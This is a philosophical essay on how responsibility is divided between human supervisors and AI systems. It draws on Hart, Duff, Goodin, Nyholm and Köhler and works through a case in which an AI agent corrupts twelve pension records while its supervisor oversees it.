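# Prospective and retrospective responsibility for AI-supported projects

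## Two directions of responsibility, and what a supervisor of an AI system does

Prospective responsibility is a duty to see to something or to guard against a kind of harm. It usually comes with a role, as when a captain has charge of a ship. Retrospective responsibility is responsibility for something that has already happened, and people mean this kind when they demand an explanation, blame someone or go to court. A captain can do everything well and still lose the ship in a storm, and nobody would blame him for the loss.

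The distinction between prospective and retrospective responsibility predates computers, but it applies directly to AI-supported projects, in which an AI system carries out a substantial part of the work toward a human goal. The supervisor of such a project is the person whose job is to oversee it, whether or not they chose, built or deployed the system. Supervisors often watch far more than they act, so when the system causes harm, the supervisor may have contributed very little to it, despite having had the job of guarding against it.

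### Hart's captain

The usual starting point is a short story in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), by the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A sea captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He was drunk every night of his final voyage, and when the ship sank with her passengers and crew, he was responsible for the loss. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. Some people thought him insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he remains morally responsible for the deaths.

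The word changes its meaning several times in that story, and Hart separated four senses of it: role-responsibility, causal responsibility, liability-responsibility and capacity-responsibility.

The captain's charge of his passengers is role-responsibility, which comes with a distinctive place in a social organisation whose duties serve other people's welfare or the organisation's aims. Hart used "role" loosely, as Karin Boxer explains in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*: if two friends on a mountaineering trip agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps, each has a role in his sense. He did not count every duty as a responsibility. A soldier ordered to pick up a piece of litter has a duty to do it, but nobody would call the litter his responsibility. Hart was unsure where to draw the line, but his best guess was that responsibilities are fairly complex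 duties that define a sphere needing care and attention over a long period. If he was right, this matters for supervisors, because a job description tends to consist of small duties (answer this, check that) that serve a larger one, and someone could perform all the small duties without fulfilling the larger one.

Causal responsibility means only being a cause of an outcome, so a storm can have it as well as a captain. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) applies Hart's scheme to AI systems and sets a low threshold, requiring only that an actor be one cause among others. It suggests testing whether the actor's contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. On that test, the captain's drinking and the weather can both be responsible for the wreck, and the captain does not escape causal responsibility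 by blaming the weather.

The doctors' verdict was about capacity-responsibility, which means having ordinary powers of understanding, reasoning and self-control. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces to Aristotle the underlying idea that people can answer for their actions only if they can grasp the considerations relevant to those actions and direct their own behaviour. Supervisors of AI systems normally have these powers, and little in the debate about them depends on whether they do.

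Finally, liability-responsibility means being open to a penalty. Hart included the findings of both courts and the moral judgment in this category. He also described the captain as behaving "irresponsibly", which he explained as failing to take one's duties seriously. Boxer argues that this is a separate sense of the word, partly because only a person who already has duties can be irresponsible about them.

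### Before and after the event

The terms "prospective" and "retrospective" add a distinction of time to Hart's list. In *Who is Responsible, for What, to Whom?* (2005), the legal philosopher R. A. Duff describes prospective responsibilities as those a person has before the event, the matters that are hers to attend to. Retrospective responsibilities are those she has after it, for what she did or failed to do. Hart's role-responsibility is prospective, and his liability-responsibility is retrospective.

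On Duff's account, a person is responsible *to* somebody for something, both prospectively and retrospectively. The legal philosopher John Gardner disagreed about the basic idea, though perhaps less than it first appears. For Gardner, responsibility is fundamentally the ability to give a true account of one's reasons, and nobody can owe an ability to anyone. But a person can owe someone the exercise of that ability, and Gardner took this to be what Duff meant. On either view, a supervisor has reason to ask whether her employer, the people the system harmed, or both have a right to her explanation.

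A person's duties beforehand help determine what others can hold against her later. Duff gives the example of truancy in English law, under which a court can convict the parent of a child who stays away from school. It makes sense to hold her responsible for the absence only because it was her job to ensure attendance. Her liability also depends on what exactly the duty requires. If she only had to make a decent effort, telling the child to go to school and punishing him when he stayed away might be enough. But the law requires attendance itself, so those efforts are no defence. One can likewise describe a supervisor's duty as a duty to take certain steps or to ensure that things come out right.

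Disagreements about blame are often disagreements about duty. Williams (2006), in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility*, gives the example of voluntary euthanasia, where people who disagree about what a doctor or relative ought to do will also disagree about whether to condemn the one who did it. He adds that it is inappropriate to hold someone fully responsible if her responsibilities were unrealistic. Porter and colleagues turn this into criteria for a fair role. Whoever assigns the role should state it clearly and fit it to its context. The person should be able to carry it out with the abilities and support she has, and it should not conflict with her other duties. A rule that requires a driver to take instant control of an automated vehicle does not meet the ability criterion.

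A fair role does not settle whether the person in it is liable or to blame when something goes wrong. Porter and colleagues treat a legal duty as necessary but not sufficient for legal liability, and a moral duty or general moral standard as necessary but not sufficient for rightful blame. An inquiry therefore has to do more than find the person whose job it was. It may also need to consider people who had no assigned duty, since they can still fall short of the care that everyone owes to others.

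### Answering, being to blame, being liable

Retrospective responsibility takes three forms that matter here, and Hart's single heading of liability hides the differences between them.

Answerability is being open to a legitimate demand to explain and justify, whether or not one was at fault. Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) gives the example of a woman who comes home to find her parked car badly damaged and hears from a neighbour that he drove into it. A sensible owner does not blame him straight away, but she expects to hear how it happened and can criticise him if he shrugs and walks off. He may have a justification, such as that he steered into the car because a small boy had run into the road, or an excuse, such as a sudden failure of steering that he had maintained conscientiously. Both replies accept that the damage was his to answer for. If somebody else had been driving,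 or if an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious at the wheel, he would deny having anything to answer for. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener calls answerability that holds without fault "strict moral answerability".

A person is blameworthy if she is a fitting target of blame, and most writers think this requires fault without an excuse. They usually set two conditions. The control condition is that the person had control over whether the thing happened. The knowledge condition is that she knew what she was doing and what might come of it, or that others could reasonably have expected her to know. In Duff's example, a guest knocks over a Ming vase and so is a cause of its breaking. He is not to blame if a child pushed him into it, because he lacked control. He is also not to blame if the host had just put the vase behind the door he opened, because he did not know it was there and nobody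 could have expected him to.

The vase example simplifies both conditions. Ignorance excuses a person only if they could not have been expected to know better, so inattention is no excuse. A lack of control at the moment of harm may also result from something the person did or failed to do earlier. Suppose the neighbour's steering failed, but he had not had the car checked for years. He could do nothing at the moment of the collision, but the owner can still blame him for the neglect that led to it.

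From here on, "liability" means a legal requirement to pay compensation or undergo punishment. (Duff uses the word more widely, to include moral blame.) Porter and colleagues explain that in the common law of negligence, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. Criminal liability ordinarily requires a forbidden act together with a guilty state of mind.

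Liability and blameworthiness can each exist without the other. A guest who carelessly breaks the vase is to blame for it, but he has not committed criminal damage under English law, which requires intention or recklessness. English law has also made it an offence to let polluting matter into controlled waters, even for someone who could not have known he was doing it. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* condemns such convictions as unjust. Making someone pay without fault is easier to defend than punishing him without fault. A car-hire contract may oblige the driver to pay part of the repair bill after an accident that was not his fault, and Williams points out that the driver accepted that risk in order to get the car.

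### In, on and out of the loop

What a supervisor could have known and controlled depends on her role in the system's operation. People usually describe this role in terms of a loop, a vocabulary with an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons. A human is in the loop if the system acts only after she approves, on the loop if it acts by itself while she watches and can intervene, and out of the loop if it acts and no human can intervene in time. For example, a bank clerk is in the loop if software prepares a transfer and waits for her to release it, and on the loop if the software sends the transfer unless she stops it.

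Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the real difference between the two clerks is causal, and that the spatial picture obscures it. They point to an influential scale of automation levels. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level six it gives her a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. On the scale this is one more step towards machine authority, but the human's causal role has changed from a gate that everything must pass through to a switch that she may or may not use.

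They define being in the loop and being on the loop relative to a decision process. A human is in the loop if and only if the process cannot produce an output without her contribution, and they call this involvement constitutive. She is on the loop if and only if the process produces its outputs by default without her, but she could intervene to prevent, modify or override an output or the process itself. This involvement is corrective. "By default" means the path the process follows when nobody outside it steps in. Because the definitions are relative to a process, one person can hold several positions at once. For example, a driver may be in the loop for lane changes, because she has to confirm each one, and on the loop for the route, because the car picks it by itself unless she overrides it.

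The causal definitions have an odd consequence for people who watch. If a supervisor looks at an output and rightly lets it through, she makes no causal difference to that output, since it would have gone through anyway. Her watching still counts for something, because she would have stopped a defective one. Once she does intervene and change the result, she becomes causally necessary for it. So a supervisor on the loop is plainly a cause of the outcomes she alters, while her part in a bad outcome that slips past her is at most an omission. (Omissions are among the things for which Porter and colleagues allow that a person can be responsible.)

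Oversight also differs in its timing. Baum and Laux call it synchronous when a human can intervene before an output takes effect, even if there is some delay, as when an office reviews decisions in a batch before releasing them. In asynchronous oversight, a human intervenes later, for example by reading the weekly logs and adjusting the system, which improves future decisions but does not change past ones. In anticipatory oversight, a human sets the limits within which the system may act and can revise them based on how it behaves. Baum and Laux do not define "out of the loop", but one of their cases comes close to it. A car's emergency braking is too quick for any driver to correct, though a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Someone who cannot stop an action may therefore still have influenced the conditions under which it occurred.

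Baum and Laux use "overseer" only for a human who is systematically prepared for the task and able to monitor consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI system. Someone who can stop the system but doesn't know when to do so is therefore on the loop without being an overseer. Baum and Laux deliberately avoid committing to a theory of moral responsibility, so their scheme determines what a supervisor was able to do but leaves open what she may be blamed for.

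### Ruth and the pension records

Ruth works for a pension fund, where she supervises an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself. The agent is moving 90,000 pension records from an old database to a new one. When it cannot reconcile two entries, it alerts Ruth, and she must answer within ten minutes, or the agent goes ahead on its best guess. She must also check a random 5% of the records (4,500) before the next payment day. The agent corrupts twelve records, and twelve pensioners go unpaid.

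Ruth is on the loop for the whole transfer. No record needs her approval, and the ten minutes are a veto window, as at level six. Her sampling is also synchronous, with a delay, because she can correct a faulty record in the sample before a pensioner misses any money. But sampling is a weak safeguard against an error this rare. Each corrupted record has a 95% chance of falling outside her sample, so even if she checks the sample perfectly, the chance that she sees none of the twelve is 0.95 to the power of twelve, or about 54%.

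The ten minutes and the 5% are Ruth's set expectations, which are what her employer told her to do. Reasonable expectations are what others could fairly demand of someone in her position. The manual may require less than that, or more than anyone could manage.

The case has five variants.

- **A.** Ruth answers every alert in time and checks her 5%. No alert comes for the twelve records, and none of them is in her sample.
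- **B.** An alert does come for the twelve records. Ruth sees it and ignores it, and the agent goes ahead.
- **C.** Ruth does everything that she does in A. She had noticed, however, that the checks were too thin, and she said nothing.
- **D.** Ruth knew when she took the post that she could not do it properly, and she took it anyway.
- **E.** Ruth does everything expected of her, but she wrote the expectations herself. The ten minutes and the 5% were her own figures.

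Variant B is included for comparison. Both of the usual conditions for blame appear to hold there, since Ruth had a warning and the means to act on it, and she failed to do something her employer had told her to do. In A she could have stopped the agent at any time, but nothing would have led her to pick out these twelve records from 90,000. Whether that amounts to control is disputed. In C she knew of a weakness in the checks but not of any particular error. D resembles the case of the neighbour who neglected his steering, because the questionable choice came long before the harm. It is also doubtful whether Ruth was ever an overseer in Baum and Laux's sense. In E she cannot say that somebody else decided how much checking was enough. If she could also have revised the figures during the transfer, she had some anticipatory control over it.

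In all five variants, Ruth had prospective responsibility for the transfer. It is much less clear what retrospective responsibility she has, especially in variant A. Can the twelve pensioners rightly blame a supervisor who did everything her employer expected, or at least call on her to answer for what happened? If they cannot, and nobody else meets the conditions either, the case may be a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one is.

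## The view that blame requires a failure to do one's part

In variant A, Ruth can tell the twelve pensioners that she did everything her employer expected of her. On one common view, that reply clears her of blame. The argument for this view has four steps.

1. A supervisory role gives the supervisor duties concerning the project.
2. A supervisor is blameworthy for a harm only if she breached a duty bearing on that harm and has no excuse for the breach.
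3. A project can cause harm although its supervisor breached no duty.
4. Therefore, the fact that someone supervised a project and the fact that it caused harm do not together establish that she is to blame.

The conclusion allows that Ruth may be to blame, but anyone who blames her must point to something she should have done and didn't. That duty need not come from her job description.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which a common view in engineering ethics supports. *The Food Warden* (Robaey, Spruit and van de Poel, 2017) reports on a workshop about a bacterial sensor that would show whether packaged meat is still fresh. It lists five conditions that writers in the field typically set for backward-looking responsibility: freedom of action, wrongdoing, foreseeability, capacity and causality. Wrongdoing is a separate condition from the other four. A surgeon may freely perform an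 operation that she knows some patients do not survive, and her patient may die of it, but she does not meet all five conditions unless she also did something wrong.

A second case gives a further reason to accept step 2. Imagine another supervisor who does exactly what Ruth did, with the same agent and the same twelve errors, but whose random sample includes one of them (the chance of that is about 46%). She stops the payment run and looks for more errors, and every pensioner gets paid. If the harm were enough to make Ruth blameworthy, only a random draw would separate her from her blameless colleague. Some philosophers accept that luck can make this kind of difference. Anyone who does not will want blame to depend on what the two women did, which was the same in both cases.

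Variant B is different because the pensioners can point to Ruth's failure to respond to an alert. But small changes to the story would alter the verdict. If she had been busy with another urgent alert during the same ten minutes, she might have an excuse. If the alert had contained so little information that a careful supervisor would also have let the agent go ahead with its guess, Ruth would still be to blame for ignoring it. It is less clear that she would be to blame for the missing pensions, since answering the alert would not have saved them.

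### Duff's principle and its limits

Duff's truancy example rests on the general principle that people are retrospectively responsible for something only insofar as they had a prospective responsibility for it. The principle limits who has to answer and for what. An accountant in the pension fund's investment department never had charge of the transfer, so he does not have to answer for the corrupted records. Ruth did have charge of it, but that does not make her responsible for a fall in the fund's investments that week.

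This is a necessary condition, and it would be a mistake to read it as a sufficient one. A person has to hold a ticket to win a raffle, but most people who hold tickets win nothing. Likewise, Ruth's having had charge of the transfer makes it possible to hold her responsible for its failures, without showing that she is to blame for them. Like the neighbour who hit a parked car to avoid a small boy, Ruth can accept that the transfer was hers to answer for and then explain why nobody should blame her. (Kiener draws on Duff in arguing that she may owe that answer even without fault.)

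Retrospective responsibility can also create new prospective responsibilities. Duff's example is a convicted offender who has to pay a fine or do community service. Once the pensions have gone missing, Ruth presumably has to help find the errors and get the money to the people who need it. If she shrugs when a pensioner telephones, she deserves blame for how she behaved after the harm, but this does not show that she was to blame for the harm itself.

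### Van de Poel on looking forward and looking back

Ibo van de Poel, a co-author of *The Food Warden*, examines the connection between the two directions in more detail in *Responsibility beyond control* (van de Poel and Sand 2023). He and Sand define forward-looking responsibility as an obligation to see to it that some state of affairs comes about. They distinguish it from backward-looking responsibility by the standpoint from which we judge, not by whether the events are past or future. We can ask today whether Ruth had a forward-looking responsibility last month, but we have to judge it as if the outcome were still open. We can also ask whether she would have backward-looking responsibility if pensions went missing next month, but we have to imagine that they already have.

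This matters because hindsight makes a supervisor's task look easier than it was. Attention now falls on the twelve records, but beforehand they were scattered among 90,000, and nobody knew there would be twelve of them, or any at all. Whether Ruth did her part depends on what she should have done then.

In his own earlier work, van de Poel described two ways someone can become accountable for a bad result. She may have had a responsibility to prevent it and not discharged it properly, or she may have caused the result by breaching a duty to do or avoid a particular thing. Both require that she had the relevant capacities, that she did something wrong, and that there was some causal connection. If she is accountable, she is also blameworthy unless she has a reasonable excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.

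The required causal connection is much weaker in the first case. Van de Poel thinks that if it was someone's job to prevent a harm, she neglected the job, and the harm happened, that is reason enough to hold her accountable. Nobody has to prove that a more diligent person would have prevented it, which is often hard to do. In the changed version of variant B, answering the alert would have made no difference, so whether Ruth is accountable for the missing pensions depends on how her job is described, even though her conduct is the same. She is not accountable if she merely had a duty to answer alerts, because her breach did not cause the pensions to go missing, but she is accountable if she had a responsibility to prevent missing pensions, because she neglected it and they went missing.

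In variant A, neither route leads to blame as long as Ruth did nothing wrong, but the pensioners can still reasonably ask her what happened. Van de Poel and Sand compare a man who suddenly slaps the woman he is talking to. She can properly ask why, even if it turns out that a seizure moved his arm, because demanding an account requires only a reasonable suspicion that he was in control. His explanation removes the case for blaming him, but it does not show that she was wrong to ask.

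### When the duty is to produce a result

The main difficulty for the argument concerns step 3. If Ruth's duties were to answer alerts and check records, harm can occur without a breach. But one could say instead that her duty was to make sure the pensioners received their money. Twelve of them did not, so the harm seems to be the breach, however carefully she worked.

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), the political philosopher Robert Goodin distinguishes duties, which prescribe actions, from responsibilities, which prescribe results. Both take the form "A ought to see to it that X". In a duty, X is a specific action of A's own, such as checking 4,500 records. In a responsibility, X is a state of affairs, and A may choose how to bring it about. If A has to see to it that the dog gets fed, it does not matter whether A feeds it, somebody else does, or it finds food in a neighbour's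 dustbin. Goodin calls a responsibility "supervisory" when X is that somebody else acts or refrains from acting, as when a commander has to see to it that his troops attack. His examples involve people, but the same form fits Ruth and her agent.

On this analysis, the small duties in Ruth's manual may depend on a larger responsibility. If checking a sample is the only way to see to it that the right pensions go out, she has a duty to check it. Goodin points out that such a duty lasts only while there is no other way to get the result. Suppose a new program could compare every payment with the previous month's. Ruth could then propose replacing the sample with the program without evading her duty. If the duty to check records mattered for its own sake, looking for a way out of it would be evasion.

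Goodin thinks people can fail in a responsibility in two ways. If the result does not come about, we say merely that the person has failed to discharge her responsibility. But she was also supposed to *see to* the result. This requires her, at least, to satisfy herself that some process is at work that will produce it, check from time to time that the process is still working as expected, and change or replace it if it no longer seems likely to succeed. If she neglects these things, she is irresponsible even if the result comes about by luck, and Goodin regards this as a much graver charge.

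This distinction offers a good reply to the difficulty. In variant A, Ruth did not fully discharge her responsibility, because twelve people did not get their pensions, but it does not follow that she was irresponsible. A supervisor who never opened a record would be irresponsible even if the agent made no mistakes and every pensioner was paid on time. Blame seems to fit that supervisor better than it fits Ruth, although only Ruth's case had a bad outcome.

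Van de Poel and Sand rely on the same passage but draw a stronger conclusion from it. They hold that someone can *fulfil* her obligation to see to it that something happens even though it does not happen, whereas Goodin would say that she has not discharged it. Step 3 is true as it stands if van de Poel and Sand are right, but it needs rewording if Goodin is right, since the missing result is itself a failure of a kind. The reworded argument would be that a harm may occur without any failure in how the supervisor went about her task, and that blame requires such a failure. The same conclusion about Ruth follows.

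Goodin also thinks that responsibilities, unlike duties, can be discharged to a greater or lesser degree. The agent transferred 89,988 of the 90,000 records correctly, or about 99.99%, but twelve people were left without a pension. If Ruth had one responsibility for the whole transfer, she nearly met it, but if she had a separate responsibility for each pensioner's money, she met almost all of them and failed completely in twelve.

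### Three readings of Ruth's duty

Ruth's duty to the pensioners may have been to guarantee the result, to take reasonable care over it, or only to follow the steps her employer listed.

| Ruth's duty | Breach in variant A? | Breach in variant B? |
|---|---|---|
| To guarantee that every pension goes out | Yes | Yes |
| To take reasonable care that every pension goes out | No, if the checks were adequate and she had no reason to do more | Yes |
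| To follow the listed steps | No | Yes |

Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, gives the best case for reading a duty as a guarantee. He argues that many of our responsibilities are primarily for outcomes, because people need to count on one another. Parents, for example, have to make sure that their children eat, and trying to feed them is not enough. Someone who says "I'll do the best I can" is warning others not to rely on him too heavily, and Adams considers this at most half a promise. A pensioner whose rent is due relies on receiving the money, and a sincere but failed attempt to send it leaves the rent unpaid.

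But Adams does not think people are always blameworthy when they fail to produce an outcome they promised. His example is Ed, a building contractor who has agreed to finish a college dormitory by August 15. Ed acts prudently and conscientiously, but an unlikely combination of strikes, accidents and bad weather leaves the building far from finished. He owes the college an explanation and an apology, and depending on the contract, he may have to accept a smaller payment however good his explanation is. Yet he may have done nothing wrong, because a risk can be reasonable to take even if it turns out badly.

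Even a guarantee would therefore change the argument from breach without defeating it. Step 3 would be false, because every missing pension would breach Ruth's duty. The argument would then depend on the last part of step 2, which requires that she have no excuse. Her care would not mean that she had kept the guarantee, but it would be a good reason not to blame her for breaking it. The law can still make someone liable despite their efforts, as it does with truancy.

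It is also doubtful that Ruth gave a guarantee in the first place. Ed signed a contract, chose his subcontractors, ordered the materials and stood to make a profit. Adams thinks that this freedom and the chance of gain help make it fair for Ed to bear the risk. In variant A, Ruth's employer decided how much checking she would do, and nothing suggests that she would have gained from a faster transfer. The pension fund itself is a better match for Ed. (Variant E, in which Ruth set the figures herself, brings her somewhat closer to him.)

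Ruth is also far from having the capacity to ensure the result. Van de Poel and Sand point out that a person has this capacity only if they can bring the result about under all possible external conditions, which they regard as a very strong requirement. To have even a 95% chance of including all twelve corrupted records in a random sample, Ruth would have to check about 99.6% of the database, or roughly 89,600 records, so many that she might as well do the transfer by hand.

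At the other extreme, we could say that Ruth only had to follow the steps listed in the manual. The advantage is that she knows beforehand what others will hold her to and can be confident of having met it. On this reading she plainly breached no duty in variant A. But the reading also clears her in cases where it should not. Suppose that while looking up a telephone number, she sees that the agent has reduced a widow's monthly pension to zero. The record is not in her sample, and no alert has come. If her duty ended with the listed steps, she could close the file and do nothing about the error. Almost anyone would blame her for that, and Goodin's account explains why, since the steps were there to get pensioners their money.

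The demand for reasonable care avoids both problems. It does not require Ruth to prevent every error, but it requires more than following the manual when she has reason to do more. Goodin's three requirements for seeing to a result help show what that care involves, and it is not obvious that Ruth met all of them in variant A. She checked the process from time to time and saw nothing that called for a change, but it is unclear whether she satisfied herself that the process would work. The agent alerts her only when it cannot reconcile two entries, so she gets no alert if it confidently copies a wrong figure. A supervisor who never asked what the alerts would miss might do everything in the manual without seeing to the result.

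A similar question is whether it was unreasonable for Ruth to check only 4,500 records. With twelve errors, she would have needed to check nearly 20,000, about 22% of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The answer depends on how burdensome the extra checks would have been, how often such agents corrupt records, how badly a missed payment would hurt a pensioner, and whether Ruth could have changed the sample size or had reason to question it. These are questions about negligence, and they become more pressing in variants C to E.

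Reasonable care is the most plausible of the three readings. On that reading, the argument from breach clears Ruth in variant A if, and only if, the checks were adequate or she could not fairly have been expected to see that they were inadequate. Her following instructions is evidence in her favour, but it cannot settle the matter alone.

### Can anyone be responsible in advance for an unpredictable system?

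So far, we have assumed that Ruth had a forward-looking responsibility. The philosopher Fabio Tollon has asked whether AI systems undermine that assumption. He is mainly concerned with the engineers who develop such systems, but the question applies to supervisors too. We ordinarily expect someone with a forward-looking responsibility to be able to check on a process and correct it. If nobody can predict what a system will do or intervene once it is running, it may seem unfair to say that anyone has a responsibility to see that things go well.

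If supervisors had no prospective responsibility for what an unpredictable system does, they would have nothing to breach, and on Duff's principle they would have no role-based responsibility afterwards either. The view that blame requires a breach would then have the awkward implication that a company could protect its staff from blame by giving them the least predictable system it could find.

Tollon himself concludes that no such gap arises. People choose whether to release a system they cannot control, and they can consider the risk posed by that lack of control before they choose. They can also examine how the system will fit into the lives of the people it affects, even if they cannot foresee every consequence. This seems right, and Ruth's case helps to show why. Anyone could have predicted that the agent might corrupt some records, even though nobody could have predicted which ones,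 and that gave someone enough reason to keep the old database and plan for corrections.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) give a more specific reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is an AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence, handling dozens of items an hour. If she approved every action, she would lose the benefit of having the agent, but reviewing general patterns afterwards would be too coarse to protect what she cares about, such as the confidentiality of unpublished work. They propose that before the agent starts, she write a "normative agenda" containing rules, constraints and values for it to work within, and conditions under which it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda for the next round.

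On their account, setting and revising such an agenda is one way to meet a prospective obligation that comes with the role. She can do this without predicting each action. For the pension transfer, an agenda might forbid the agent to overwrite the old records and require it to stop if any pension changed by more than a small amount. These rules could prevent many errors that nobody had thought of individually, but not all of them, and Baum and colleagues themselves discuss the danger that an agenda will give people an illusion of control.

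Unpredictability can also add to a person's responsibilities. Robaey and colleagues describe a proposal that the owners of a new technology should be responsible for learning about it, so that they can act when unknown risks begin to appear. Van de Poel and Sand argue that it can be reasonable to take on a forward-looking responsibility for something one does not yet control, and then try to gain more control over it. They do not say that people must always do this, and it would often be more than morality requires.

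The reply works best for people who have the authority to set limits, investigate problems and change the system. In variant A, Ruth's employer had fixed the ten-minute window and the size of the sample, and there is no sign that she could have rewritten the agent's rules. She could still watch for errors and report any she noticed. But whoever at the pension fund had the power to decide whether the agent was safe enough to use, and under what limits, was the first person responsible for doing so.

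## The view that supervising makes one responsible for the outcome

The argument from breach depends on Ruth having failed to do something, whereas a rival view bases her responsibility on the position she held. On this view, the twelve missing pensions are her responsibility even if she broke no rule, because she was in charge of the transfer and could have stopped it at any time, and the agent cannot answer for anything. The best material for defending this view is in the philosopher Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), although he does not go quite as far himself.

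### Acting together with a machine

Nyholm begins with two crashes from 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google admitted that it was partly responsible. In May, a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had not detected, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla, by contrast, said that its customer was always in control and responsible. Both companies then promised to improve their cars.

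Some philosophers feared that nobody might be responsible in such cases. Robert Sparrow had argued this about autonomous weapons. Their programmers cannot fully predict or control them, a commander's orders do not fully determine what they do, and punishing a machine that cannot suffer makes no sense. Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone does not remove responsibility. Someone who chooses to use a device she knows is dangerous and random can be responsible for the harm it does. There would be a gap in responsibility only if the machine acted independently of people, and he thinks that cars and military robots do not.

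To show this, Nyholm sorts agents by what they can do. A very simple agent pursues a goal while responding to its surroundings, like a robot that searches a room for objects of a certain shape and drops them in a bucket. Other agents also follow rules while they pursue their goals. A rule-following agent has supervised agency if some authority also watches it and can stop it or take over. Responsible agency requires the ability to understand criticism and to defend or change one's conduct in response. An automated car has supervised agency without responsible agency, and Nyholm thinks the same is probably true of a small child.

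Nyholm also uses children to explain when a supervised agent is acting alone. A child who plays with its toys while its parents watch is acting alone. If a parent tells the child to rake the leaves and checks that it does so properly, the child is serving the parent's goal, and Nyholm counts this as something they do together, even if the child does most of the work. A car is like the child raking leaves, because it does not decide to go to the grocery store or choose the traffic rules it follows.

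His argument can then run as follows.

1. An automated system pursues its goal under the supervision of people who can stop it or take over.
2. People also set that goal, so the system is acting together with them.
3. If two partners act together and only one of them is capable of moral responsibility, that partner is responsible for what they do when she starts and supervises the activity, even if the other does most of the work.
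4. So people are responsible for what the system does.

In the third step, Nyholm compares cases that he numbers and later writers refer to by name. In Adult/Child, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. The adult is clearly the responsible one. In Driver, a person travelling in a car on autopilot supervises the driving and would take over if necessary. In Company, the car's makers monitor how it performs and update it until it drives as they think it should. Nyholm holds the traveller responsible in Driver and mainly the makers responsible in Company. He treats a military robot the same way, as a partner of the officers who set its goals and will stop using it if it performs badly.

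### From the bank to the garden

Nyholm deliberately starts from two cases, Driver and Company, in which the technology works as intended and nothing goes wrong, and asks who is responsible for how the car performs. Readers can easily agree that the traveller is responsible in Driver, but they may only mean that it is her job to look after the driving, which is prospective responsibility. Someone could agree that she is responsible in this sense and still want to know what happened before blaming her for a crash.

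Adult/Child does support blaming the adult, but she does more than supervise. She also sets the goal and commits a serious crime, which includes giving a child a gun. We would blame her even if nobody got hurt. The other cases lack this fault, and in Ruth's case different parties set the goal and supervise.

| Case | Who sets the goal | Who watches and can step in | Is the project wrong from the start? |
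|---|---|---|---|
| Adult/Child | The adult | The adult | Yes |
| Driver | The traveller | The traveller | No |
| Company | The traveller chooses the destination, and the makers decide how the car drives | The makers, through updates | No |
| Variant A | The pension fund | Ruth | No |

Part of the garden analogy still holds when the project is legitimate. Suppose the parent shows the child how to rake and stays close by, but the rake breaks a sheet of glass that a neighbour left under the leaves. The neighbour will raise the matter with the parent rather than the child, and it would be a poor reply for the parent to say that the child did the raking. But the parent had no reason to expect glass there, and the neighbour has no reason to blame her.

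Two useful points still hold when the example changes. Responsibility does not pass to a partner who cannot bear it, and a person does not escape responsibility just because she did little of the work. These points count against a supervisor who says "the computer did it", but they do not show that she is to blame when she supervised well.

Ruth is also more like a babysitter than the parent. The parent might set the child to work and go out, leaving a babysitter to watch. The babysitter should stop the child if it starts hitting the greenhouse, and we would blame her if she were asleep. But if she was watching properly and the glass broke anyway, it seems harsh to blame her for a job that somebody else started. Nyholm says people are responsible because they initiate, supervise and manage what the machine does. Ruth only supervised, and her employer decided much of how she should do it.

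Nyholm was arguing against the claim that no human could be responsible, and he does not claim to have settled how much responsibility each person bears. He also allows for real responsibility gaps where people lose control of a machine altogether. The view that Ruth is to blame in variant A therefore needs more support than his cases provide.

### Using the machine as an instrument

In *Instrumental Robots* (2020), the philosopher Sebastian Köhler accepts that current systems have supervised agency and agrees with Nyholm about who is responsible in the three cases. But he rejects the second step of the argument because he thinks one can supervise something without acting together with it.

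Two people who go for a walk together differ from two strangers who happen to walk side by side. Philosophers usually say that the first pair share an intention, but they disagree about what this involves. On Margaret Gilbert's account, the partners take on obligations to each other, which a machine cannot do if it is not a moral agent. John Searle treats intentions of the form "we intend" as a basic biological phenomenon, so his account excludes machines as well. Köhler therefore gives Nyholm the benefit of Michael Bratman's account, which is the least demanding of the three. For Anna and Ben to share an intention to walk, Bratman requires the following:

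- Anna intends that they walk, and so does Ben.
- Each intends that they do so because of both intentions, and through detailed plans that fit together.
- All of this is common knowledge between them.

Driver need not meet even the first condition. The car may have the goal of reaching an address, in the thin sense in which a chess program has the goal of winning, while the traveller intends to use the car to get home. Neither has to intend that they drive home together for the car to do its job. Köhler considers the objection that master and servant can act together without being equals. He answers with Scott Shapiro's extension of Bratman's account, on which the subordinate fits its plans to the authority's orders. That changes how the plans come to fit together, but the two must still share an intention, and supervision does not guarantee that they do.

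Köhler was writing about systems such as self-driving cars and game-playing programs. An agent that stops to consult Ruth and revises its work in response to her answer comes closer to having plans that fit with hers. Even if some such agents do act together with people, Köhler's main point stands, because Ruth's supervision alone wouldn't show that they do.

Köhler himself proposes that people are responsible for AI systems as they are for other things they use as instruments, including animals. A trainer who sells police dogs must train each dog well enough for its work, make sure a handler can control it, and tell buyers about the risks. A handler must know those risks, check that the dog is ready for the task, and avoid treating it in ways that make it more dangerous. Köhler thinks using a dog is morally no different from using a random machine if each has a five per cent chance of hurting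 a bystander. Designers and users of AI systems have more control over them than trainers and handlers have over dogs, so he would hold them to stricter standards. He explains even Adult/Child this way, since the adult uses the child to rob the bank.

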